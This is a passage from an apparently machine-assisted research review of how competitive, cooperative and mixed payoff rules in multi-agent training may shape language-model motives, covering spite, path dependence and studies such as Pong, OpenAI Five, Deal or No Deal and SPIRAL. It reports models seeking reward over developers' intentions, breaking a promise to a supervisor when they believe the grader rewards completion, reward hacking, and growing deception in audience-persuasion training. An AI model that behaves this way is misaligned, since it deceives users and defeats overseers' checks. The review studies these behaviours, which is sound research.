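| Narrow habit | Behaviour fades | Little or no harm | No change | Plays as before |
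| Proxy goal | Behaviour stays | Pays to cause harm | Harm if the other party has something to lose | Still causes harm |
| Ruthless character | Behaviour stays | Often causes harm | Colder or more hostile | Changes little |
| Reward-seeking | Behaviour stays | Stops causing harm | Depends on what grading the model imagines | Starts cooperating |

A test that only changes the wording can rule out a narrow habit but can't distinguish between the other three. A real model may also have learned a mix of the four.

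### Four routes to spite

Spite would be the most harmful proxy goal for a model to learn from competition. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes vengefulness, hostility towards particular groups and a general wish to harm, but not punishment used purely as a deterrent. Spite makes damaging conflict more likely, because a spiteful agent minds its own losses less when its opponent suffers too. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite.

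Spite can benefit a player by committing it to a threat. Suppose one player proposes how to split 10 points, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A responder that cares only about its own points will accept 1. A responder that would rather see a greedy proposer get nothing might reject anything below 4, and a proposer that knows this will offer 4. The spiteful responder earns more and never has to carry out its threat. Macé and colleagues expect similar pressure in games like Chicken, where one player's aggression makes aggression less rewarding for the other.

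However, the proposer has to know about the spite. In the economic models that Macé and colleagues draw on, selection does not favour preferences about others when nobody can observe those preferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a further obstacle because it gives an agent no credit for what its co-players learn between games. Training can therefore favour spite in this way only if co-players can recognise a spiteful agent during the game, perhaps from its messages, or if a developer selects among whole agents after their co-players have adapted.

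Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward. If a developer keeps only the highest-scoring agent, an agent can improve its chance of selection by damaging the others, even if none of them react. Two-player constant-sum games are weaker evidence for this route than they appear, because raising one's own score and lowering the opponent's take the same moves, so training doesn't select for or against spite. Training does select for spite when an agent benefits from giving up some of its own points to make a rival lose more, as can happen under relative rewards or selection by rank.

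A model may also learn spite from human examples. People sometimes retaliate when they have nothing to gain. In economic experiments, for example, they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. A model trained to imitate such people can score well by learning a taste for revenge. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict, so their transcripts contain more rivalry than the payoffs justify. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing before they play any games, so game training might only amplify what they have already learned.

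The remaining route is a failure of generalisation. Human vengefulness probably evolved as a deterrent, but people often take revenge in ways that deter nobody. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which Jackson and colleagues report that people choosing a punishment attend more to whether it matches the offence than to whether it prevents future harm. A model that learned to punish because it was strategically useful might likewise punish when it isn't.

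Training may also fail to correct an excessive punishment, because a threat that works is never carried out. Suppose two agents cooperate throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each earning 3 points per round, and each would respond to a defection by defecting for ever (a strategy known as grim trigger). As long as nobody defects, an agent that would forgive after one round earns the same reward, and so does an agent that would give up points to inflict extra damage, so the training update does not favour any of them. Macé and colleagues conclude that training would not select against the harsh punishments. They add that a simple urge to punish may be easier for a network to learn than a calculation of how much punishment would deter.

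Random exploration weakens this argument somewhat. A model that samples its actions will occasionally defect by accident. If ten rounds remain, permanent punishment leaves each player with 10 points, whereas one round of mutual defection followed by cooperation gives each 1 + 9 × 3 = 28. That difference can affect training, but only in games where an accident happens. If a well-trained model defects by mistake once in a thousand games, the other 999 contain no information about how severe its punishments should be. A developer who tests the model only against cooperative partners would not find out how severe its punishments are.

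All four routes are theoretical. Spite could score well or go uncorrected under these conditions, but that doesn't show that a language model would learn spite when other patterns earn the same reward.

### Whether early motives survive

A motive learned in a game also has to survive the rest of training. Macé and colleagues consider the case where training is highly path-dependent, meaning that the order of events matters. In their scenario, a model first acquires a loose set of proxy motives. These later settle into a coherent goal, and by then the model understands training well enough to protect that goal by earning high rewards. If an early desire to harm rivals became part of the goal, it could survive years of friendly-looking behaviour. To prevent this, developers would have to predict which proxies a given environment creates and how they combine, and Macé and colleagues are not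 confident that either is possible.

If path dependence is low, the early games matter much less, and the final motives depend on the whole training objective and the kinds of solutions networks tend to find. Competitive training could still contribute to spite, because a model that adopted its training objective as its own goal would also adopt the part that rewards beating others.

Simple models of reinforcement learning give some support to path dependence. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of sub-policies. Sub-policy i has a share pᵢ of the model's behaviour and earns reward rᵢ, while the mixture averages R̄. Under gradient ascent, the parameter that sets the sub-policy's share changes at the rate

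pᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

If two sub-policies earn the same above-average reward, but a model uses one 50% of the time and the other 5%, training reinforces the first ten times as strongly, so its lead grows although it is no better. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of dynamic "rich-get-richer" and argues that developers should pay attention to the dispositions a model has before heavy reinforcement learning begins. By this reasoning, the same competitive game could make one model spiteful and leave another merely competitive, depending on the dispositions each started with.

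The formula also shows how an early motive can disappear. If later tasks reward it less than average, rᵢ − R̄ becomes negative and its share falls. A motive is most likely to persist if later training never activates it, or if it produces the same behavior as competing motives and so receives the same reward.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is the best measured of the four accounts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developer's intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the experiment had to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the developer wants.

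Højmark and colleagues wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented false claims as fact. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards a feature f and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. They trained a second copy on the reverse. Their measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

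grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, other authority prefers not-f) − rate of f (grader prefers not-f, other authority prefers f)

With a single copy, a change might occur only because the documents made the feature more salient to the model or led it to infer that users liked the feature too. Comparing two copies with opposite beliefs reduces both problems. Teaching the beliefs through training also avoids stating them in the prompt, where a capable model might recognise a test.

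Some of the features were coding style choices, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a one-line expression. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gaps between the other authorities stayed comparatively flat, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

The full paper on these experiments, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a larger effect in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found it needed the tool to finish its task.

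| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only that figure might have called the model honest. The results also suggest that what guided the model's behaviour was still changing late in the run, which is relevant to path dependence.

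Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known dispositions. They trained three models, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap was for the authority it had been trained to favour. The average grader gap was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had internalised the hacking less.

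It is not yet clear how widely the o3 result applies. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the length of training, the environments or the model itself. Neither experiment involved games with co-players.

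### Why a mix of games may favour reading the payoff rule

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses those pressures as quantities that researchers can measure and compare. They tested it across different training pipelines and models.

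Diverse training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose that a pattern doubles in strength for every 100 training games in which it helps, and that a developer runs 1,000 games. A habit suited to one game starts 100 times as strong as a general pattern of working out what the grader rewards. If all 1,000 games are the same, both double ten times and the habit remains 100 times as strong. If the developer divides the 1,000 equally among ten different games, each game's habit doubles only once, while the general pattern still doubles ten times and ends up about five times as strong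 as any of the habits. This assumes that the general pattern works equally well in every game and that the strength it gains in one game carries over fully to the others.

Varied training environments favour any general pattern that scores well across them, though, and reward-seeking is only one such pattern. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic also works across many environments without being reward-seeking. The same is true of honesty, if every environment rewards it.

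Concern for co-players does badly in a mix that contains all three payoff structures. Helping a co-player raises the reward in a common-payoff game and lowers it in a constant-sum game, so updates from the two kinds of game push the trait in opposite directions. A wish to harm co-players has the same problem, since it is rewarded in constant-sum games and penalized in common-payoff games. A model can do well in both by working out how its score depends on the co-player and then helping or harming accordingly. A developer might choose such a mix to avoid making a model too aggressive or too trusting, and end up with one that follows the payoff rule and has no settled attitude to the other players.

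This model would look cooperative in every environment that rewards cooperation, but it would cooperate only as long as it expected cooperation to score well. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to adapt quickly to new incentives, since they mainly need to update their beliefs about what earns reward. A few examples might be enough, as might a description of the scoring in the prompt, if the model trusts it. The model would have no particular loyalty to its own copies. In Redwood's example, one reward-seeking instance would readily report another to gain reward. That could make collusion between copies less likely, but it would also let an outsider redirect the model by offering it something it counts as reward.

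The model can also misread the rule. OpenAI notes that a model may recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. In a negotiation with no stated score, a model that looks for a payoff rule has to guess, and after many constant-sum games it may assume that the other party's loss counts in its favour. It would then act much like a spiteful model until something changed its belief about the scoring.

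A model can also learn the payoff rule in a more benign way, by following instructions. Most games state the player's goal, so such a model will compete when told to compete and share when told to share. It earns the same rewards as a reward-seeker as long as the instructions match the scoring. Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish the two in a multi-agent game. Researchers would train one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader scores the joint total, and another on documents saying that it scores the model's own points. They would then tell both copies to maximise the joint total. If the model follows instructions, both copies would cooperate, but if it seeks reward, only the first would.

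## Experiments that change only the payoffs

To isolate the effect of a payoff rule, an experiment has to change only that rule and keep the environment, model and training method fixed. Few studies do this. The cleanest example, also one of the oldest, uses the video game Pong.

### From rivalry to rallying in Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate neural network to control each paddle in Pong, using the screen image as input. A player who missed the ball always lost 1 point, and the opponent received ρ, which the experimenters lowered from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.25. The game is ordinary zero-sum Pong when ρ is +1, but when ρ is −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so their payoffs are identical.

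Adjusting the reward-sharing weight w would not have produced this range. In a zero-sum game, the co-player's payoff is always the negative of the agent's own, so own payoff + w × co-player's payoff equals (1 − w) × own payoff. Raising w from 0 to 1 weakens the reward signal until it vanishes, and no value in between favours a long rally.

After training, each pair played ten games, with these average results for six of the nine values of ρ:

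| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies stayed short over most of the range, then became far longer between −0.5 and −0.75. The pairs with long rallies had learned to keep both paddles at the top edge of the screen, where a random movement could push them in only one direction, and pass the ball back and forth horizontally. They did not do this in every exchange, which is why the last two averages have standard deviations of more than 500 hits.

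For any ρ between 0 and −1, an endless rally is the best outcome for both players. But a player that expects someone to miss soon is better off scoring than conceding. The scorer loses half a point less than the conceder at ρ = −0.5 and only a quarter of a point less at ρ = −0.75, so the incentive to compete shrinks as ρ falls.

The serving times suggest that the cooperative players were avoiding penalties. Between equal players, an exchange is worth (ρ − 1)/2 to each on average, which is 0 in ordinary Pong and −1 under the common payoff. Once ρ reached zero, no exchange could earn anything, and the agents stopped serving. The ball came back into play only when a random action launched it, after about 400 frames. Avoiding penalties explains both why the agents kept the ball up for hundreds of hits and why they avoided starting a rally, without assuming that they liked their partner or the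 game.

Changing ρ also changes the strength of the training signal. In ordinary Pong, each point gives one agent +1 and the other −1, but when ρ is zero, the only reward is the −1. In the version published in 2017, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that their absolute values had the same sum under every rule, and rallies again lengthened abruptly when ρ was −0.75. They also matched the competitive agent against unfamiliar opponents, and it beat an agent trained against the game's built-in player by 21 points to 2 on average. This tested skill under the same payoff rule, so it doesn't show how a pair trained to rally would play once scoring was rewarded.

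### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, controlled a team of five characters called heroes. The contest between the two teams was zero-sum, because each hero's reward had the average reward of the enemy team subtracted from it. Within a team, a parameter called team spirit set how far the heroes shared their rewards. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward of hero i as

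rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is the hero's individual reward (unrelated to the ρ in Pong), ρ̄ is the team's average and τ is team spirit. Because the hero's own reward is one fifth of the average, the weight on each teammate relative to the hero itself is w = τ/(5 − 4τ). A team spirit of 0.5 sounds like the halfway point, but it counts a teammate's reward at only a sixth of the hero's own.

Berner and colleagues wanted heroes to share rewards fully by the end of training, because only the team can win, but they started with a team spirit of 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training. Full sharing from the start would reward a hero for whatever its four teammates did, making it hard to learn which of its own actions helped. In short comparison runs, beginners improved fastest with a team spirit of 0, and somewhat stronger players improved fastest with 0.5. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to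 be best later still, but the runs were too short to show it. They measured a skill rating, so the experiment shows how fast a team learns to win, but not whether a hero trained to share would help anyone outside its team.

The benefit also depends on the task. *Megaverse* (2021), a set of simulated 3D environments, raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps of training for groups of two and four agents. Sharing rewards helped groups of both sizes build a tower, but it made no difference or lowered performance in every other task. In those tasks, agents could score fairly well while ignoring one another, so sharing made each agent's reward a less clear signal of how well it had acted and brought little benefit.

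Early in the OpenAI Five project, the developers drew team spirit at random for each game from four values and let the agent observe the value, hoping to produce both selfish and selfless games. They could then have tested a single network under all four payoff rules, but they soon dropped the idea because it did not seem to help. They later had a problem with Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. In a second training run that included the item from the beginning, the agents got worse as they began to use it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the problem did not appear in the original run because the item was added only after team spirit had reached 1. They did not test this explanation, but if they are right, the order in which an agent encounters a payoff rule and a new opportunity can affect what it learns.

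### One negotiation under three objectives

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) applied the same idea to language models. In its game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items and can earn at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, and then each submits a private proposal listing the items it will take. Both players score if the two proposals add up to exactly the items available, and otherwise both get zero.

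If X is the first player's points and Y the second's, the first player's reward is

R₁ = X + λY

and the second player's is the mirror image. The λ here is the w of earlier sections. Liao and colleagues set it to 0 (which they call semi-competitive), +1 (cooperative) and −1 (strictly competitive). Suppose the first player can choose between a deal worth 8 points to itself and 2 to its partner and a deal worth 7 and 5. With λ at 0 it prefers the first deal, 8 to 7. With λ at +1 it prefers the second, 12 to 10, and at −1 it prefers the first by a wide margin, 6 to 2.

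The researchers trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, by filtered behaviour cloning. The model plays 500 games against itself, and each game yields two transcripts, one from each player's side, with that player's reward attached. The researchers keep only the transcripts with above-average rewards and fine-tune the model to imitate them. They repeat the process with the updated model for up to ten rounds. Because the model only imitates the transcripts that were kept, the training never directly penalises bad play.

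The payoff rule determines which transcripts the model learns from. With λ at +1, both players in a game get the same reward, so the model learns from both or from neither. With λ at 0, it may imitate one side of a lopsided deal and not the other. With λ at −1, the average reward is always zero, and the basic filter keeps only the side that came out ahead.

Here are the results for the two objectives under which training worked. Cooperative scores are the sum of both players' points. A deal is efficient if no other division would give one player more without giving the other less.

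| | Semi-competitive, before → after | Cooperative, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Score with its own copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Score with a human | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Games ending in a deal, own copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Games ending in a deal, human | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Games ending in an efficient deal, own copy | 2.2% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Games ending in an efficient deal, human | 8.9% → 49.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

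The cooperative scores look twice as good mainly because they count both players' points. The cooperative model's 12.1 is about 6 points per player, against 5.8 for the semi-competitive model. The models differed more in the quality of their deals. When each played with a copy of itself, the cooperative model made an efficient deal in almost every game that ended in agreement, and the semi-competitive model did so in about half. This difference disappeared with human partners, where roughly 60% of the cooperative model's deals were efficient, and slightly more of the semi-competitive model's. The cooperative model's efficiency dropped partly because people sometimes didn't finish reading long messages, which the model had learned to write with a partner that always read them.

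Most of the improvement came from learning to finish the game. Before training, GPT-3.5 failed to reach a deal with its copy in more than nine games out of ten, often because it invented items or contradicted itself. Because point values are whole numbers and the average scores were 0.4 and 0.7, the first-round filter kept any transcript that scored at least one point. The first round therefore taught the model almost the same thing under both objectives, which was to reach some deal. The games with humans fit this reading. Under the semi-competitive objective, scores with humans rose over the rounds of training (a correlation of 0.29), but not among games that ended in a deal (−0.04).

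The two objectives did change how the models talked. Cooperative conversations grew longer, and the models often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them. Semi-competitive conversations got shorter and used fewer different words. Both models became more reliable, though. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the messages, and it found false or inconsistent statements in 27% of semi-competitive messages before training and 6% afterwards. The cooperative figures fell from 24% to 4%. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues had found that self-play in the same game made models more deceptive. Rewarding a model for its own points evidently doesn't have to teach it to lie, at least over ten rounds in a game where both players get nothing if they misunderstand each other.

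Strict competition went badly because of how the game scores failed negotiations; hostility had little to do with it. When λ is −1, a failed negotiation gives both players zero, and a player who gets less than the other from a deal scores below zero. That player does better by blocking the deal, so two capable players would never agree on an uneven split. Positive scores were so rare that Liao and colleagues loosened the filter to include games that ended in an even deal, which in effect rewarded agreement for its own sake.

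The model then learned to write down what its opponent should receive instead of what it wanted. If two copies agree that one gets two books and the other gets one, and both make this swap, their proposals still add up to three. The swap fails against an opponent that follows the rules. Agreement rates rose in self-play, but results against GPT-4 did not improve, and about 95% of preliminary games with humans ended without a deal. This is another case of the left-or-right coordination problem, and it is not evidence about whether competition makes a model spiteful.

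Two gaps in the design limit what the study can show about dispositions. First, Liao and colleagues changed the prompt along with the reward, so a difference between the trained models could come from the instructions they read during the game. The semi-competitive prompt, for instance, told the model to maximise its own points and to push back on unsatisfactory offers. Second, each model played only under the objective it had trained on. Liao and colleagues never asked the cooperative model to bargain for itself, or the semi-competitive one to maximise the joint total, so the results cannot show whether a model became more cooperative or just better at the game it trained on.

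### Training on competitive games, cooperative games or both

Yuan and colleagues directly compared competitive and mixed training using MARSHAL, their system for training one model on several games. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a small version of poker), the cooperative card game Mini Hanabi, and combinations of these. In Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own and have to infer what a partner's hint means.

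They then tested each model on seven sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge, using two existing multi-agent systems: AutoGen, where agents work together on an answer, and a debate system, where agents argue opposite sides. Without game training, the model averaged 79.1 in AutoGen and 72.5 in the debate system.

| Training games | Mini Hanabi score | AutoGen average | Debate average |
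|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 50.5 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Kuhn poker | 45.0 | 81.5 | 74.5 |
| Both competitive games | 24.5 | 80.3 | 75.2 |
| Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 81.5 | 73.7 |
| All three | 54.3 | 82.2 | 76.0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that cooperative games are necessary for skills to carry over to cooperative tasks. They cite a result in AutoGen, where the model trained on all three games scored 1.8 points higher than the one trained only on the two competitive games. This evidence is weak. More than half of the gap comes from one set of competition mathematics problems, on which the better model solved two more out of 30. The model trained only on poker also scored the same in AutoGen as the one trained only on Hanabi.

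In Hanabi, a model trained on either competitive game alone scored fairly close to the Hanabi specialist, but the model trained on both scored less than half as much. If competitive payoffs prevented a model from learning to cooperate, the two single-game models should have done badly too. Differences between individual training runs may be larger than the effect of the payoffs.

The games also differ in much more than their payoffs. Hanabi trains a model to read hints, noughts and crosses trains it to plan on a board, and poker trains it to act when some information is hidden. Any of these skills might help a model answer questions in a group. All the agents in the test systems are meant to produce a correct answer, so a high score is evidence only of skill, not of a cooperative disposition.

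### One dilemma, several rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, come closest to varying the payoff alone and then testing elsewhere. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector earns 4 points and the other payoffs are the 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. The model faced either a fixed tit-for-tat player or a second model that was also learning. Four reward rules applied to the same game:

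- the model's own points
- both players' points added together, which they call utilitarian
- a penalty for defecting against someone who has just cooperated, which they call deontological
- the model's own points combined with that penalty

The first two rules correspond to w = 0 and w = +1, which are on either side of the threshold for cooperation with these payoffs, w = 1/3.

The prompt avoided the words "cooperate" and "defect", calling the choices action1 and action2, and asked for the highest possible score in points. This improves on Deal or No Deal because any difference between the models has to come from the reward rather than the instructions. Tennant and colleagues also switched the reward halfway through some runs and found that training on moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned when rewarded for its own points. Some of the moral strategies carried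 over to other games with payoff tables.

How much this proves is disputed. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game, after too many training steps, to be good evidence of general moral learning. *Pedagogical Games* reports a more demanding test, also with moral rewards, in which a model fine-tuned only on numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a shared pot, not on two-player games of reciprocity. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability. So the choice of mixed-motive game can affect what carries over. Neither result covers the competitive end of the scale, where a reward would count the other player's loss as a gain.

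### The experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained language models under constant-sum, mixed-motive and common payoffs in one environment and then tested every model under all three rules. *Same Method, Different Task* (November 2026) proposes part of this design. It would compare ordinary language models, models that face lasting consequences within an episode, and models trained on such consequences, in both zero-sum and mixed-motive games. It argues that multi-agent training software already exists and that redirecting it to mixed-motive goals would be cheaper than building anything new. But the proposal compares ways of making an agent. Isolating the effect of training payoffs would require varying the payoff rule an agent trains on separately from the rule it later plays under.

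A crossed design could start from Deal or No Deal with three groups of models, trained at w = −1, 0 and +1. Each group, along with the untrained model, would then play under all three rules, giving twelve combinations. If training only teaches a model to follow whatever scoring rule it reads, the three trained groups will behave alike under the same rule. If training leaves a disposition, they will still differ. For example, a model trained at +1 would give up more for its partner than the others do when all are told that only their own points count.

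Full negotiations would be a poor measure of this by themselves, because a model trained at −1 might fail to find good joint deals for lack of practice. Simple choices between two finished deals avoid this problem. In the earlier pair, the model chooses between 8 points for itself and 2 for its partner, or 7 and 5. It prefers the second deal if 7 + 5w is greater than 8 + 2w, which means that it values its partner's points at more than a third of its own. Testing for spite requires a different pair, such as 7 and 5 or 6 and 1. A model that chooses 6 and 1 gives up one point to make its partner lose four, which makes sense only if w is below −1/4. A few dozen such pairs would give an estimate of the weight each model actually applies, which could be compared with the weight it was trained on.

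The earlier experiments suggest several precautions. The game needs a rule for dividing the items when talks fail, or agents in the constant-sum version will again end up vetoing each other. Test partners should be models from outside the experiment, so that private conventions like the swapped proposals aren't mistaken for hostility. Each payoff rule needs several independent training runs, because the Hanabi scores were so erratic. The training signal should also be similarly strong under each rule, as in the second version of the Pong study.

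The prompt needs the most care. One set of models should train with the scoring rule stated in the prompt, and another with the same neutral prompt under every payoff structure. Models told the rule can earn full reward just by following instructions, while the others have to learn it from the rewards alone. If payoffs do shape dispositions, the effect should be easier to find in the second set.

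## What constant-sum training leaves behind

Until someone runs that comparison, the evidence on constant-sum training comes from studies with other aims. Most used competition to improve models' reasoning, so they measured reasoning. A few looked for deception or resistance to misuse, in contests that also involved a judge or an audience.

### Why contests suit self-play

In self-play on a constant-sum game, the learner always faces an opponent of about its own strength. Liu and colleagues, who built the self-play system SPIRAL, compared this with training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model trained against Gemini won no games at step 16 and 62.5% by step 384, so its opponent went from too strong to easily exploited. The self-play model, playing a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier, won between 50.9% and 52.3% at every stage they checked. After training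 on Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, the self-play model also averaged 43.4 on eight reasoning tests, while the model trained against Gemini averaged 33.4, slightly below the 34.0 it started with.

Wins are also easy to score, because the game program decides them and nobody has to label anything. But the score is only as reliable as the program. Li and colleagues, whose GameSmith system uses language models to write new games, tested their checks on 30 deliberately broken versions of three games. When they reversed the winner throughout a game, which would have trained a model to lose, the rewards still added to zero and every game still ended properly, so the mechanical checks found nothing wrong. They caught the fault only by having a second model write its own version of the rules and comparing the results.

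There is a theoretical attraction as well. Write u(x, y) for Row's average payoff when Row plays strategy x and Column plays y, and let x\* and y\* be an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Column cannot gain by switching away from y\*. Since Column gains exactly what Row loses, no switch by Column can hurt Row either:

u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) for every y

Row is therefore guaranteed at least the equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent. One seat may have an advantage, but a player who takes each seat half the time and plays the equilibrium strategy in both will average at least zero against anyone. Equilibrium strategies carry no such guarantee under other payoff structures. In the coordination game with left and right, both players choosing left is an equilibrium, but if the co-player switches to right, Row's payoff falls from 1 to 0. The co-player also loses a point by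 switching, but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't rule the switch out.

The equilibrium guarantee is modest. In matching pennies, showing heads half the time earns zero on average even against a player who always shows heads, though a more observant opponent would beat that player every round. Self-play may also fail to reach the equilibrium, since two simple learners in matching pennies can keep cycling through strategies without settling. Because one copy's win is the other's loss, a model's average payoff in zero-sum self-play stays at zero however good it becomes, so developers need a different test to see whether it has improved.

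### Gains on reasoning tests

SPIRAL's three training games are noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. They value these goods differently, so a trade can benefit both, which makes the underlying situation mixed-motive. But the reward depends only on who wins, so the game is constant-sum in training, and each player has a reason to refuse a trade that helps the other more.

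Liu and colleagues trained models by self-play on all three games for 400 steps and then tested them on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Average scores rose from 34.0 to 44.5 for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 39.5 to 49.6 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 25.8 to 33.8 for Octothinker-8B-Base. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised its score only to 39.7, and doubling the number of games did not help. Self-play still outperformed imitation when they repeated the runs with three random seeds.

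Models that had already had more training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points and a model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning system by 1.4. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and 47.9 after further training on the games. A developer could therefore get much of the headline gain from mathematics training.

To find out what carried over from poker to mathematics, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The similar rates of case-by-case reasoning are weak evidence of transfer by themselves, since mathematics calls for case analysis anyway. The rise in test scores is better evidence,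 because the games contained none of the test material.

With GameSmith, Li and colleagues extended the approach from three games to 29 families of games. The model first learns to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that plays these games against itself, and then learns by self-play. For comparison, they had Qwen3-32B solve ordinary reasoning problems and trained each model on the same amount of text from its solutions. The scores are averages over 13 reasoning tests.

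| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play as well | After imitating non-game reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 53.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 61.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which does not directly involve the payoff rule. Self-play, the stage where the model itself wins and loses, added 0.3 to 2.8 points. Increasing the number of game families from four to 23, while holding the number of recorded games fixed, also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average after imitation from 59.1 to 63.5.

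Neither team reports testing models for honesty or generosity, or testing how they behave once a game stops being competitive. Liu and colleagues mention cooperative games as future work. The closest result is in MARSHAL, where a model trained on two competitive games did badly at the cooperative card game Hanabi, but a Hanabi score measures skill rather than willingness to cooperate.

SPIRAL's test games include Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions. The results are probably weak evidence about honesty. Qwen3-4B-Base won 49.6% of these games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 84.0% afterwards. The ordinary instruction-following version of the same model won 75.5% with no game training, and a version trained only on noughts and crosses, which has no hidden information, won 79.9%. Most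 of the rise therefore probably comes from learning to follow the rules of a text game. The rules also assign the liar's role, so a player who lies well is following instructions and may be honest elsewhere.

### Training models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that competition can make a trained model less honest. El and Zou fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message most of them chose and discarded the other. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also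 learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the model to stay truthful.

GPT-4o then compared new messages with the facts the model had been given and flagged false or misleading ones. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged as deceptive, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
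| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

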